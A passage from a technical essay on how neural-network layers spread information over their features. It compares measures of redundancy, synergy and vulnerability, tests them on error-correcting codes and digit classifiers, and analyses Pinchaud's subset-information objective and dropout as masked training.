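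A scheme that tolerates a missing feature may not tolerate a wrong one. If the features 1, 0 and 1 arrive as 2, 0 and 1, the decoder can detect an error because the third is no longer the sum of the first two. But the three possible pairs now give three different answers, and if each feature is equally likely to be wrong, each answer is equally likely to be right. If every feature takes a wrong value one time in ten, the best decoder is right 81.5% of the time, compared with 90% for a single noisy copy of Y. The scheme still carries slightly more information than that copy, 1.07 bits against 1.02, because the failed check identifies many of the answers that are guesses.

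### How far the fragility claim holds

Much of the disagreement about fragility comes from two definitions of synergy. *From Babel to Boole* (2023) treats it as certain that synergy excludes information in any single source, and as reasonable that it also excludes information in any smaller combination of the sources. Under the stricter definition, which makes both exclusions, synergy is information that only the complete set provides, so losing any feature destroys it by definition. Under the looser definition, which makes only the first, synergy may survive the loss of a feature, as it does in the two-out-of-three scheme. Gutknecht and colleagues point out that the two definitions coincide only when there are two features, which is probably why two-bit XOR examples make synergy look fragile in general.

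*Functional Information Decomposition* (2025) states formally that removing any participating input eliminates at least part of the synergy. This is correct for independent inputs, since each adds the most when all the others are present. It is wrong for the two-out-of-three scheme, which has synergy even though removing one input eliminates none of it.

Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, write that synergy "is fragile" and that the failure of even one element can disrupt it. They define synergy as information that a group provides but no smaller subset of it does. Each pair of features in the two-out-of-three scheme is such a group. Losing one member disables that pair, but another pair still has the information, so a system made of fragile groups can still tolerate the loss.

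They also cite a dissenting paper, *Dynamical noise can enhance high-order statistical structure in complex systems*, in which Orio, Mediano and Rosas (2023) call the fragility of synergy a misconception. Orio and colleagues simulated rings of 17 on-off cells, in which a fixed rule sets each cell's next state from its own state and those of its two neighbours. They ran each rule for 800 steps from every possible starting pattern, flipping cells at random with various probabilities. They measured the result with *O-information*, which is positive when redundancy dominates among a set of variables and negative when synergy does.

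Under rule 97, redundancy dominated without noise and synergy dominated at intermediate noise. But the total dependence among the cells did not rise, and Orio and colleagues suggest that the noise had destroyed redundancy instead of creating synergy. Under rule 60, where each cell becomes the XOR of itself and one neighbour, noise steadily destroyed a highly synergistic pattern. Rules containing more XOR operations also tended to be sensitive to smaller amounts of noise. The experiments show that noise can make synergy dominate, but they give little reason to think that XOR-style information withstands noise.

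O-information also helps show which structures favour redundancy and which favour synergy. In *Statistical Dark Matter*, Liardi, Rosas and colleagues (2026) prove that if features are conditionally independent given the target, the features and target together are never synergy-dominated. If the target is a function of independent features, possibly with some randomness, they are never redundancy-dominated. Redundancy rarely dominates in random systems. When Liardi and colleagues drew random Gaussian systems of eight variables, they needed more than a thousand draws to find one in which it did. They caution that real systems may differ, since evolution may select for redundancy that protects against errors. Because O-information measures only the net balance, it can also hide dependence. For the two-out-of-three features and their target, it is exactly zero, the same as for unrelated coin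 tosses.

Riedl and Rosas also cite a study of language models by Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues, who examined attention heads, the components that combine information from different positions in a text. The researchers measured the strength of each head's output at each token, then scored every pair of heads for synergy, meaning how much the two jointly, rather than separately, predicted their later activity. Disabling high-synergy heads damaged performance on complex tasks more than disabling redundant ones did.

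This fits the fragility claim, but the scores describe the heads' own activity rather than the correct answer, and they cover only two heads at a time. In the two-out-of-three scheme, every pair of features is purely synergistic about Y, so a pairwise score would rank all three as highly as possible, even though any one of them could fail without any loss of information about Y. Gutknecht and colleagues make the same objection to an earlier study that linked damage to pairwise synergy, noting that the rest of the layer may still hold all the information.

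## Measuring redundancy and vulnerability in a network

Partial information decomposition can in principle show what pairwise scores miss, because it sorts all the information in a layer by which groups of features provide it. In practice, it works only for small sets of features.

### Why a full decomposition does not scale

Four terms describe two features, but three features need more, because some information might be available either from B_1 alone or from B_2 and B_3 together, but in no other way. Every such list of alternatives needs its own term. *Information Dynamics of Language Communication* (2026) gives the number of terms as 4, 18 and 166 for two, three and four features. The count follows the Dedekind numbers, which grow faster than exponentially. Five features need 7,579 terms, six need about 7.8 million and seven about 2.4 trillion.

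The amounts of redundant, unique and synergistic information also depend on how they are defined. Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026), in *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*, count at least 19 competing approaches. Their main example has two independent coin tosses as features and the pair of results as the target. Each feature carries 1 bit about the target, and both together carry 2. Williams and Beer's original measure assigns the features 1 bit of redundancy even though they are independent, which leaves 1 bit of synergy and no unique information. A measure that assigns them no redundancy gives each feature 1 bit of unique information and leaves no synergy, and both decompositions are consistent with the measurable amounts.

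Redundancy is hard to measure partly because the word has more than one meaning. According to *What Is Redundancy?*, inputs can be interchangeable for prediction without sharing any information, and only shared information can serve as a term in a decomposition.

### Degree of redundancy and degree of vulnerability

Gutknecht and colleagues avoid both problems by calculating two averages over the terms without calculating the terms themselves:

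degree of redundancy = sum of I(Y;B_i) / I(Y;B)

degree of vulnerability = sum of I(Y;B_i|B_−i) / I(Y;B)

The degree of redundancy is the average number of single features that provide a given bit of the information. This is because I(Y;B_i) includes everything that B_i provides on its own, so a bit that three features each provide appears three times in the sum. The degree of vulnerability is the average number of features whose individual loss would destroy a given bit. If losing any one of three features would destroy a bit, that bit appears in three of the losses I(Y;B_i|B_−i).

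The choice of definition does not change the averages. In the example with two coin tosses, the original measure gives one redundant bit, which counts twice, and one synergistic bit, which counts zero times, so the average is 1. If both bits are classed as unique instead, each counts once and the average is still 1.

Computing the degrees of redundancy and vulnerability for m features requires 2m + 1 mutual information values: one for each feature, one for each set with exactly one feature missing, and one for the whole set. Five features require 11 values.

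| Three features | Degree of redundancy | Degree of vulnerability |
|---|---|---|
| COPY | 3 | 0 |
| UNIQUE | 1 | 1 |
| XOR | 0 | 3 |
| Any two reveal Y | 0 | 0 |

Redundancy and vulnerability can both be low or both be high. In the modulo-3 scheme in the last row, redundancy is zero because no feature alone provides any information about the target, and vulnerability is zero because no feature is indispensable. For an example where both are high, suppose the target consists of two bits. If three features are copies of the first bit and the parity of three others gives the second, both degrees are 1.5.

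With only two features, the measures always add up to 2, so one falls by as much as the other rises. By the chain rule, I(Y;B_1) + I(Y;B_2|B_1) = I(Y;B). The same holds with the features swapped, and adding the two equations gives the result. With more features, some information can require two features without depending on any particular one.

The earlier results about diminishing returns also limit the degrees of redundancy and vulnerability. If features are conditionally independent given the target, redundancy is at least 1 and vulnerability is at most 1. If features are independent of one another, redundancy is at most 1 and vulnerability is at least 1. The five features that each matched Y 80% of the time, with independent errors, have a redundancy of 1.8 and a vulnerability of 0.5.

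A vulnerability of zero guarantees safety only against the loss of one feature. COPY would survive a second loss, but the modulo-3 scheme would not.

### The redundancy-synergy index and degeneracy

Neuroscientists had long used a simpler summary, the *redundancy-synergy index*. In the sign convention of Gutknecht and colleagues, it is

sum of I(Y;B_i) − I(Y;B) = (degree of redundancy − 1) × I(Y;B)

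so that positive values mean redundancy. Other papers subtract in the opposite order, and positive values then mean synergy. For two features the index is exactly redundancy minus synergy. For more features it is lopsided: a bit that k features each provide counts k − 1 times, but a synergistic bit always counts −1. Suppose a target consists of three bits, one with four copies and two available only as parities. The index is 3 − 2 = +1, which suggests redundancy even though two thirds of the information is synergistic. The index also gives no location. *Multivariate information measures* (2011) reports that it detected the synergy in a test system but could not identify the features involved.

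Gutknecht and colleagues add a counterpart, (1 − degree of vulnerability) × I(Y;B). It equals the older index for two features but can differ for three or more.

*Group Redundancy Measures Reveal Redundancy Reduction in the Auditory Pathway*, by Chechik, Globerson and colleagues, is an early application of the index to larger groups of cells. The researchers recorded 16 cells in the midbrain and 19 in the auditory cortex of anaesthetized cats while playing sounds based on birdsong. The midbrain cells were much more redundant, whereas the information in the cortical cells added up almost linearly. When the researchers examined how single spikes encoded short stretches of sound, the redundancy became significant only in groups of more than ten cells, so a study of pairs would have missed it. But they had not recorded the cells simultaneously, so they assumed that the cells' responses were independent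 given the sound. Under that assumption, the index can show redundancy but never net synergy.

Tononi, Sporns and Edelman (1999) measured *degeneracy*, the ability of different parts of a system to do the same job, by averaging over subsets of the system. Kocaoglu and Alexander (2022) set out the calculation for a network of m elements in *Degeneracy measures in biologically plausible random Boolean networks*. An experimenter injects random noise into a subset of k elements and measures the mutual information between that subset and the network's output. The experimenter then averages this over all subsets of size k and subtracts k/m of the mutual information for the whole network. Degeneracy is the sum of these differences over k.

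Degeneracy is therefore the area between the curve of information against subset size and the straight line k/m. For the three-feature systems without the injected noise, it is 1 for COPY, 0 for UNIQUE and −1 for XOR. It is also 0 for the modulo-3 scheme, because the scheme's deficit at one feature cancels its surplus at two. The degrees of redundancy and vulnerability distinguish the scheme from UNIQUE because they measure the two ends of the curve separately.

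Using the whole curve takes a lot of computation. Kocaoglu and Alexander worked with networks of ten on-off nodes and concluded that the calculation is infeasible for even moderately sized networks. A network of 100 such nodes has 2^100 possible states, and a simulation would need at least that many steps to visit them all.

### An error-correcting code under noise

Gutknecht and colleagues tested the two degrees on the Hamming (7,4) code, which adds three parity bits to a four-bit message so that a receiver can correct any single wrong bit. The seven received bits are the features, and the target Y is one of the message bits. Y appears directly in position 3, and it also equals the parity of the bits in positions 1, 5 and 7, among other combinations. Each bit flips independently with the same probability. Their formulas give these values:

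| Chance that a bit flips | Information about Y | Degree of redundancy | Degree of vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 bit | 1 | 0 |
| 1% | 0.99 bit | 0.93 | 0.16 |
| 5% | 0.90 bit | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 10% | 0.71 bit | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| 20% | 0.35 bit | 0.80 | 1.20 |
| 30% | 0.13 bit | 0.93 | 1.12 |

Without noise, only bit 3 provides Y on its own, so redundancy is 1. Vulnerability is still 0 because the receiver can rebuild any missing bit from the others.

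A little noise makes bit 3 unreliable, so the receiver now needs the parity relations to correct it. Redundancy falls because those relations provide information only in combination. Vulnerability rises because each bit now helps correct errors in the others, and no combination of the others can fully replace it.

With heavy noise, the parity relations fail sooner than bit 3, because each combines several noisy bits. Bit 3 then provides nearly all the remaining information, and the degrees of redundancy and vulnerability both return towards 1, their values for UNIQUE. Redundancy and vulnerability rise together between 10% and 20% noise.

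Both degrees are ratios, so interpreting them requires the second column. The degree of redundancy is the same at 30% noise as at 1%, but at 30% the receiver has lost 87% of the information about Y.

### Removing neurons from a digit classifier

The main test in a trained network used MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits. Gutknecht and colleagues trained a classifier with five hidden layers, three of them with five neurons each, and rounded every activation to one of eight levels. They repeated the training ten times from different random starting weights, and the trained networks recognized an average of 95.5% of new digits. During training, vulnerability fell in all three small layers in every run.

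They then set one neuron at a time to zero, for a total of 150 removals across the three layers and ten runs. For each neuron, they compared the accuracy lost on new images with the neuron's share of the vulnerability, I(Y;B_i|B_−i) / I(Y;B), measured on the training images. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 means perfect agreement. Differences between layers could explain part of that figure, but the correlation was also positive within each layer, at 0.47, 0.61 and 0.83 from the earliest to the last.

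Common shortcuts for judging a neuron's importance did worse. The researchers tried the size of the incoming and outgoing weights, two activation statistics, and a gradient-based score that engineers use to decide which neurons to delete. None correlated significantly with the damage in all three layers.

Further networks used dropout in one of the small layers, silencing one randomly chosen neuron for each training image. Vulnerability in that layer fell roughly a hundredfold, while the intact network's accuracy hardly changed. Removing a neuron then reduced accuracy by less than 0.3% on average, compared with 2.8% to 16.9% in the standard networks, depending on the layer.

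Redundancy, by contrast, rose only moderately, and only in the earliest of the three layers. The networks became much less dependent on any one neuron, but single neurons did not become much more informative. This suggests that combinations of neurons served as backups for one another.

The comparison favours dropout in one respect, because the test silenced one neuron in exactly the way that training had, and the later layers had already adapted to this failure. The small drops in accuracy therefore reflect that adaptation as well as better-protected information. They do not show how accurate the networks would be with two missing neurons or with random values.

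### From lost information to lost accuracy

*Fano's inequality* converts lost information into a minimum error rate. Suppose a decoder chooses among M classes and is wrong with probability p. Someone who sees its answer does not know whether it is right, which leaves at most h(p) bits of uncertainty, where h(p) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p. If the answer is wrong, M − 1 classes remain, which adds at most p × log₂(M − 1) bits on average. After feature B_i fails, the actual uncertainty about Y is at least what it was before plus the information lost, so

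h(p) + p × log₂(M − 1) ≥ H(Y|B) + I(Y;B_i|B_−i)

If a layer identified ten digits perfectly before the failure, losing half a bit makes any decoder, even a retrained one, wrong at least 5.7% of the time. Losing one bit raises the minimum to about 13.5%. If one of m neurons fails at random, the same inequality relates the average error rate to the average loss, which is the degree of vulnerability times I(Y;B)/m. A layer with high vulnerability therefore cannot be safe against random failures, however good the decoder is.

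The inequality sets no maximum. A frozen decoder can fail even when it uses every copy of the information. Suppose three features are copies of a fair bit, and the output neuron gives 1 when their sum exceeds 2.5 and 0 otherwise, so its output always matches the bit. If one feature sticks at 0, the sum never exceeds 2, so the neuron always gives 0 and is wrong half the time. The vulnerability is zero, and lowering the threshold to 1 would restore perfect accuracy.

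Removing a neuron from a trained network combines both effects, which is one reason to expect a correlation below 1. The correlation was weakest in the earliest layer, perhaps because more frozen layers lie between those neurons and the output.

### Small layers and rounded activations

The number of mutual informations grows linearly with the number of features, but the data needed to measure them can grow much faster. Five neurons with eight levels each have 32,768 possible patterns, fewer than the 60,000 training images. Ten such neurons would have about a billion. Almost every image could then have its own pattern, even with one neuron missing. The measured vulnerability would then be close to zero, even if a decoder could not use the remaining neurons on new images.

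Gutknecht and colleagues treat the training images as the whole population, which makes the calculation exact for those images but does not solve this problem for new ones. The main trends were the same when they repeated the experiment with six and ten levels. All these networks used rounding during training, so the results may not carry over to ordinary networks with continuous activations, let alone to large pretrained models.

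The second network was larger, with up to 2,048 activations in a layer. It compressed photographs of faces through a narrow middle layer and then reconstructed them, so the target was the photograph itself. When the middle layer had 128 neurons, vulnerability was zero in every layer, up to numerical error. This is unsurprising because identifying one of 100,000 training photographs takes only 16.6 bits, and six activations with eight levels each can hold 18 bits.

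The differences in redundancy are more informative. Layers after the middle one were more redundant than layers of the same size before it. When the researchers varied the middle layer from 12 to 20 neurons, wider versions had higher redundancy and lower vulnerability.

Large groups also make the degree of redundancy harder to interpret. In magnetic recordings from the brains of 54 resting adults, Gutknecht and colleagues estimated how well the past activity of 61 regions predicted the next activity of another region, beyond what that region's own past predicted. The average redundancy was 2.88 and the average vulnerability 0.55. If no term of the decomposition is negative, at least (redundancy − 1)/(m − 1) of the information must be available from two or more single features. Here m is 61, so this guarantees only about 3%, because a small amount of information shared by all the regions could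 produce the same average. The vulnerability is more informative, since it implies that at least 45% of the information did not depend on any one region.

An average can also hide opposite structures in the same layer. Gutknecht and colleagues describe a two-bit target in which one bit is the XOR of B_1 and B_2, and B_3 and B_4 are both copies of the other bit. Both degrees are 1, the same as for UNIQUE, although half the information is as fragile as possible and the other half has a backup. Listing the terms for each feature before adding them up shows the difference. B_1 and B_2 each provide nothing alone, but a bit is lost if either fails. B_3 and B_4 each provide one bit, and either one can fail without any loss of information.

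## The objective that maximises information in every subset of features

Gutknecht and colleagues measure how a trained network spreads information over its features. Pinchaud had earlier made that spread a goal of training. The method prepares a network one layer at a time, before an ordinary round of training on the labels. Each layer receives an input V, which is either the image or the previous layer's features, and turns it into features B. Training adjusts the layer to maximise

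sum over n of v_n × [sum of I(Y;B_S) over all subsets S of n features]

where the weights v_1 to v_m are positive numbers that the researcher chooses. Mutual information between subsets and labels already had a long history in feature selection. There, as Gao, Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2016), in *Variational Information Maximization for Feature Selection*, describe it, the aim is to find one subset of existing features with as much information about the label as possible. Pinchaud's objective scores every subset at once, and training changes the features themselves.

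### How often each bit counts

The chain rule shows what the weights do. Let g_n be the average of I(Y;B_i|B_S) over all subsets S of n features and all features B_i outside them. This is what a feature adds, on average, when n others are already in view. An average subset of n features then carries g_0 + g_1 + … + g_(n−1). If C(m,n) is the number of subsets of size n, the whole objective becomes

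sum over n from 0 to m − 1 of W_n × g_n, with W_n = sum over k > n of v_k × C(m,k)

Pinchaud writes the same thing as a sum over every pair of a subset and a feature added to it, so each pair's weight is W_n divided by the number of such pairs, (n + 1) × C(m,n+1).

W_n shrinks as n grows. Information that a feature provides alone belongs to g_0 and counts in subsets of every size. The one bit in an XOR of all m features belongs to g_(m−1), so it counts only once, in the full set. Raising the weights on small subsets raises the score of individually informative features but does not change the score of the XOR.

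The earlier measures can be recovered from the score by choosing particular weights. With weight 1 on single features and 0 elsewhere, the score is the degree of redundancy times I(Y;B). With weight 1 on subsets that lack exactly one feature and 0 elsewhere, it is (m − degree of vulnerability) × I(Y;B). With weight 1/C(m,n) on each subset of n features, it is (m + 1)/2 × I(Y;B) plus the degeneracy that Kocaoglu and Alexander calculate, without their injected noise.

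### Which features score highest

Two binary features are enough to compare the main cases.

| Target | Features | B_1 alone | B_2 alone | Both | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fair bit | COPY | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2v_1 + v_2 |
| One fair bit | UNIQUE | 1 | 0 | 1 | v_1 + v_2 |
| One fair bit | XOR | 0 | 0 | 1 | v_2 |
| Two fair bits | both copy the same bit | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2v_1 + v_2 |
| Two fair bits | one bit each | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2v_1 + 2v_2 |

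Whatever the weights, COPY scores highest for a one-bit target, while for a two-bit target, splitting the bits scores v_2 higher than copying one of them. With more features, a subset of n binary features can't carry more than n bits, and features that each copy a different bit reach this limit in every subset. So if the target has at least as many independent bits as there are features, the highest-scoring features have no redundancy.

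When features outnumber bits, a feature that combines bits may score higher than one that copies a single bit. Suppose three features serve a two-bit target, and the first two each copy a different bit. The third could repeat the first bit or hold the parity of both. Each feature alone carries 1 bit in either case. If the third repeats the first bit, the three pairs carry 1, 2 and 2 bits. If it holds the parity, every pair carries 2 bits, so the score is higher by v_2. The parity version is an erasure code, since the target can be recovered from any two features. The objective can therefore favour a feature that is the XOR of the target's bits, even though it penalises a target that is the XOR of the features.

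Pinchaud does not specify the weights. A natural choice is to weight each subset by the probability that exactly those features survive, given the failures the designer expects. If each of the m features survives independently with probability q, a subset of n features gets the weight q^n × (1 − q)^(m−n), and the score is the average information in the surviving features. The modulo-3 scheme, in which any two of three features reveal the target, then scores higher than UNIQUE when q is above one half and lower when q is below one half, where two survivors are less likely than one.

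Too much weight on single features can give a less informative set of features the higher score. Suppose two features can either copy one reading that is right 80% of the time or take separate readings that are each right 78% of the time, with independent errors. The copies score 0.56v_1 + 0.28v_2 and the separate readings score 0.48v_1 + 0.41v_2. If v_1 is more than about 1.7 times v_2, the copies score higher, even though together they carry a third less information about the target.

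### Why nobody can compute it directly

A layer of m features has 2^m − 1 non-empty subsets. For 20 features that is about a million, and for the 1,024 features in one of Pinchaud's networks it is about 10^308.

A single term can also be infeasible to estimate, because the possible patterns soon outnumber the training examples as features are added. Sixteen binary features have 65,536 possible patterns, more than the 50,000 digits that Pinchaud used for training. Feature selection is also difficult, even though it needs to find only one subset. Gao and colleagues note that finding the best subset is NP-hard in general, and that most methods use approximations that consider a few features at a time.

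They use a lower bound instead. For any decoder that assigns probability q(Y|B_S) to the correct label,

I(Y;B_S) ≥ H(Y) + average of log₂ q(Y|B_S)

If a decoder predicts well from a subset of features, that subset must contain at least a certain amount of information, which we can establish without counting patterns. Applying the decoder to randomly drawn subsets is a practical substitute for computing the full sum over subsets, and is essentially what dropout does.

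### Pinchaud's surrogate

Pinchaud took a different route and derived a *surrogate*, an easier quantity to optimise in place of the original. The derivation splits each conditional information into two entropies,

I(Y;B_i|B_S) = H(B_i|B_S) − H(B_i|Y,B_S)

and then looks for separate ways to raise H(B_i|B_S) and lower H(B_i|Y,B_S).

Random noise would raise a feature's entropy without making it useful. Pinchaud therefore raises the information that features carry about the layer's input V. This can be done with an unsupervised model, which learns without labels, such as an autoencoder or a restricted Boltzmann machine (a network of on-off units that learns to assign high probability to the inputs it has seen). This is the surrogate's *information term*. The term doesn't distinguish between the shape of a digit and the thickness of the pen, so the labels have to enter elsewhere.

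The information about V could still be concentrated in a few features, so Pinchaud adds penalties that spread it out. If the features are binary and V determines them completely, a feature that fires (takes the value 1) with probability p carries h(p) bits about V, the entropy of a coin with that bias. Features that fire equally often therefore carry equal amounts of information. If all pairs also fire together equally often, each feature adds the same amount of information to any one other. Pinchaud sets this joint rate to p², which makes each pair of features independent. A comparison network trained on digits without this *pairwise term* learned some features that added no information beyond what another feature already carried.

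The penalties stop at pairs because of the cost. A layer of 1,024 features has 523,776 pairs and about 178 million triples.

A low firing rate p, known as *sparsity*, controls how much information each feature adds in larger subsets. Suppose four features together carry 2 bits about V. If each carries 1 bit alone, Pinchaud's bound guarantees only a third of a bit from the next feature. If each carries half a bit alone, every feature adds exactly half a bit, whichever others are already included, because otherwise the total would fall short of 2. But sparser features carry less information individually, as h(p) falls from 1 bit at p = 0.5 to 0.29 bit at p = 0.05. Pinchaud warns that too much sparsity may reduce the information in smaller subsets.

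That leaves H(B_i|Y,B_S), the uncertainty about a feature when the label and the features in S are known. Knowing other features can't increase this uncertainty, so H(B_i|Y) is an upper bound for every subset. Training can therefore lower m bounds, one per feature, instead of a sum over exponentially many subsets. With K equally likely classes and a firing rate of at most 1/K, H(B_i|Y) is lowest when the feature fires in only one class. Pinchaud assigns each feature to a class before training and adds a penalty, the *class term*, for firing on inputs from any other class. With ten classes and a firing rate of p = 0.05, a perfectly trained feature fires on half the images in its class and on no others. It carries 0.19 bit about the class, whereas a feature that fires equally often in every class carries none.

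Pinchaud also argues that the class term makes features conditionally independent given the target. This is true when the sum of H(B_i|Y) reaches zero, since features with no uncertainty left given Y can't depend on one another. Before that point, reducing the sum can make the features more dependent. Suppose Y is a fair bit and two features each match it 80% of the time, with independent errors. Replacing them with two copies of one feature that matches Y 90% of the time lowers the sum from 1.44 to 0.94 bits, but raises the total correlation given Y from 0 to 0.47 bits.

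Where conditional independence does hold, it solves much of the problem of frozen decoders. The best decoder is then *naive Bayes*, which multiplies one factor per feature:

P(Y|B_S) is proportional to P(Y) × product of P(B_i|Y) over the features in S

When a feature is known to be missing, the decoder leaves out its factor. The remaining product is still the best prediction from the surviving features, so the decoder needs no retraining. It is more harmful if a missing feature reads as zero without the decoder knowing, because the decoder treats the zero as evidence against the feature's class. If the feature normally fires on half the images in that class, one false zero halves the odds of the class relative to each of the others.

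### Gradual decline and full protection

Pinchaud justifies the objective by arguing that when some features are noisy or misleading, others can "fill the gap". Yet the abstract describes the surrogate's features as non-redundant.

Part of the contradiction disappears because Pinchaud's spreading penalties limit overlap in information about the input V, while the objective concerns information about the label Y. For example, pointed ears and whiskers are different parts of a photograph, so two features that detect them share little information about the picture. They still share a good deal of information about the label, because both indicate a cat.

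The rest of the contradiction is real, because ears and whiskers tend to appear together. Writing TC(B|Y) for the average total correlation once Y is known,

I(Y;B) = sum of I(Y;B_i) − TC(B) + TC(B|Y)

When features carry overlapping information about the target, the sum of their individual information about it exceeds the information they carry jointly, so TC(B) must be larger than TC(B|Y). In the ideal case for redundancy, the features depend on one another only through the target, with TC(B|Y) = 0 and TC(B) well above 0. A penalty that pushes TC(B) towards zero works against this redundancy.

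If the features are fully independent, both overall and given Y, the two correlation terms vanish for every subset, and the information a subset carries about Y is the sum of what its features carry individually. The degrees of redundancy and vulnerability are both 1. Losing feature B_i reduces the information about Y by exactly I(Y;B_i), and the remaining features don't make up for any of it. Bi and colleagues make the same point when they write that nearly independent features lack alternative pathways for recovering missing information.

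This is still much better than XOR, and more predictable than UNIQUE, which keeps either all of the information or none. With ten independent features that carry equal shares, losing any three leaves 70% of the information, and losing any nine leaves 10%. Copies would preserve all of the information until the last one fails, instead of losing it gradually, but they use more capacity.

The surrogate itself doesn't guarantee gradual decline, because it checks only pairs of features. In the erasure code above, where the features are two target bits and their parity, every pair is independent both overall and given Y. Redundancy is 1.5 and vulnerability is 0, so the code is fully protected against one failure. The three features of XOR meet the same two pairwise conditions, so the pairwise term doesn't distinguish XOR from the code, even though XOR has no protection. Pinchaud's class term does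 exclude XOR, because it requires each feature to indicate a class by itself.

Self-supervised learning trains networks on unlabelled data. Its methods that penalise correlations between pairs of features can also miss redundancy among three or more features. *Beyond Pairwise Correlations* (2024) proposes measuring how well a linear function or a neural network can predict one feature from all the others. For two coins and their parity, the average correlation is zero and a linear function predicts no better than chance, but a neural network can predict each feature perfectly from the other two.

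### Two independence conditions in conflict

Features that are independent both overall and given Y are also hard to come by. Suppose Y is a fair bit, and a binary feature fires with probability a_1 when Y is 1 and a_0 when Y is 0. A second feature has the corresponding probabilities b_1 and b_0. If the two are independent given Y, their overall covariance is

(a_1 − a_0) × (b_1 − b_0) / 4

Overall independence makes this zero, so one of the features must fire equally often in both cases and carry no information about Y. So if binary features meet both conditions for a yes-or-no target, at most one of them can be informative, which is UNIQUE again.

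Geiger and Heckerman (1993), in *Dependence and Relevance*, show more generally that when all variables are binary and every combination of values has nonzero probability, two variables that are independent given any subset of the other variables must belong to separate, mutually independent groups. A target can't belong to both groups, so it must be independent of one of the two features. They also give an example outside this class, in which a third variable records the results of two fair coins. The coins are independent whether or not we condition on the record, and each gives one bit of information about it. The record is the two-bit target from the scoring table, and this example is why gradual decline is possible with four classes but not with two.

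Adding classes doesn't fix Pinchaud's surrogate, because the class term allows each feature to fire in only one class. Two features that each fire with probability p overall therefore each fire with probability Kp within their own class.

| The two features belong to | Joint rate if independent given Y | Joint rate set by the pairwise term |
|---|---|---|
| different classes | 0 | p² |
| the same class | Kp² | p² |

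Features of different classes never fire together, so they are not independent overall. They are independent given Y, because at least one of them is then always 0. Pinchaud's pairwise penalty becomes infinite when the joint firing rate is zero, so training can satisfy the class term only approximately.

If two features of the same class are independent given Y, they fire together K times as often as the pairwise term allows. With ten classes and p = 0.05, each feature fires on half the images in its class. Independent features would therefore fire together on 25% of those images, but the pairwise term allows only 2.5%. To meet it, the two features must fire on almost entirely different images, so that at least one fires on 97.5% of the class instead of 75%. This makes the pair more informative but also more fragile, because losing either feature reduces coverage from 97.5% to 50%, rather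 than from 75% to 50%.

Larger groups can't take turns this way. A layer of 1,000 features has 100 for each of ten classes. If all pairs within a class fired together at rate p², the number of features firing on an image of that class would have a negative variance, which is impossible, unless each feature fired on at most about 1.1% of the class's images. At any higher rate, the features can't satisfy all the penalties exactly, and the result depends on how strongly the researcher weights each term.

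Gao and colleagues found a related conflict in feature selection. Many methods assume that the selected features are independent of one another given the candidate feature, and also given both the candidate and the label. Both assumptions hold only for data with a very particular structure, in which the candidate is more informative than all the selected features together. In that case, the method should have picked the candidate first.

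The amount of redundancy the surrogate produces depends on which penalty dominates. If the class term dominates and the features are independent given Y, they become redundant about the target. One example again has ten equally likely classes, with features that each fire on half the images in their class.

| Features per class | Information about Y | Degree of redundancy | Degree of vulnerability |
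|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.66 bits | 1.12 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 2.91 bits | 1.92 | 0.37 |
| 10 | 3.32 bits | 5.62 | 0.01 |

A single firing feature identifies the class, and with ten features per class, another is almost certain to fire if one fails. This nearly full protection comes from the label penalty together with conditional independence, and the pairwise term would remove much of it.

A later objective directly targets a different kind of redundancy. In *Redundancy Maximization as a Principle of Associative Memory Learning in Hopfield Networks*, Blümel, Schneider and colleagues (2025) trained networks that store patterns and restore them from corrupted versions. During training, each neuron receives input from the other neurons and a teaching signal that gives its correct value. It adjusts its weights to maximise the information about its own output that these two sources share. With only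 two sources, the full decomposition has four terms, so it is practical to calculate. Networks of 100 neurons stored up to 1.59 patterns per neuron, compared with about 0.14 under the classical learning rule. But maximising the ordinary mutual information between the output and the teaching signal worked just as well, reaching 1.62. Below that capacity, they found, training could maximise this mutual information only by making the input from the other neurons agree with the teaching signal, so redundancy arose without an explicit term for it in the objective.

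## Training on random subsets of features

Pinchaud's surrogate replaces the sum over all subsets with penalties on single features and pairs. *Masked training*, of which dropout is the best-known version, keeps the sum but samples subsets from it. For each training example, it hides a random subset of the features and trains the decoder to predict the target from the rest.

### The masking bound

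Let S be the set of features that survive the draw, and suppose the decoder knows which ones they are. The lower bound that Gao and colleagues use then applies to each subset, and the gap between the bound and I(Y;B_S) is the decoder's error. Averaging over the random draws gives

average I(Y;B_S) = H(Y) − masked loss + decoder error

H(Y) minus the masked loss is therefore a lower bound on Pinchaud's objective when each subset is weighted by the probability of drawing it. Training lowers the masked loss, which raises this bound.

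Suppose two features, B_1 and B_2, are copies of the same fair coin toss, and masking hides each independently with probability 0.3. Both are hidden 9% of the time, so the visible features provide 0.91 bit on average. A decoder that reads only B_1 has to guess whenever B_1 is hidden, so its masked loss is 0.3 bit and the bound is 0.7 bit. If it learns to use B_2 when B_1 is hidden, the loss drops to 0.09 bit and the bound becomes exact. Without masking, both decoders have zero loss, so ordinary training does not favor the second one.

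If B_2 were an unrelated coin toss, no decoder could get the loss below 0.3 bit. Lowering it further would require changing the features, for example by making B_2 a second copy. Masking hidden features can improve both the features and the decoder. Masking raw inputs can improve only the decoder, which is then the whole network, because the data fix how much information each subset of inputs carries about the target. The network can learn to use redundancy already present in its inputs, but masking them can't add any.

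Dropout weights each subset by its chance of being the one that survives. In terms of g_n, what a feature adds on average when n others are already in view, the objective is the sum of all the g_n, each multiplied by the probability that more than n features survive. For ten features, these multipliers include:

| Dropout rate | What a feature provides alone | What it adds to four others | What it adds to all nine others |
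|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.35 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.001 |
| 80% | 0.89 | 0.03 | 0.0000001 |

The bit in a ten-way XOR belongs in the last column. Raising the dropout rate from 10% to 50% reduces its weight to almost zero, while information that single features provide keeps nearly all its weight.

Other ways of masking weight the subsets differently. When Gutknecht and colleagues silenced exactly one neuron per image, all the weight was on subsets with one feature missing, so the objective penalised vulnerability directly. This may explain why vulnerability fell so much in their networks while redundancy rose only moderately. If the expected failure is the loss of a whole sensor, the mask should hide all of that sensor's features together.

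### Missing features that look like zeros

Standard dropout sets hidden features to zero without marking them, so the decoder doesn't know S, and the identity gains a term:

average I(Y;B_S) = H(Y) − masked loss + decoder error + ambiguity

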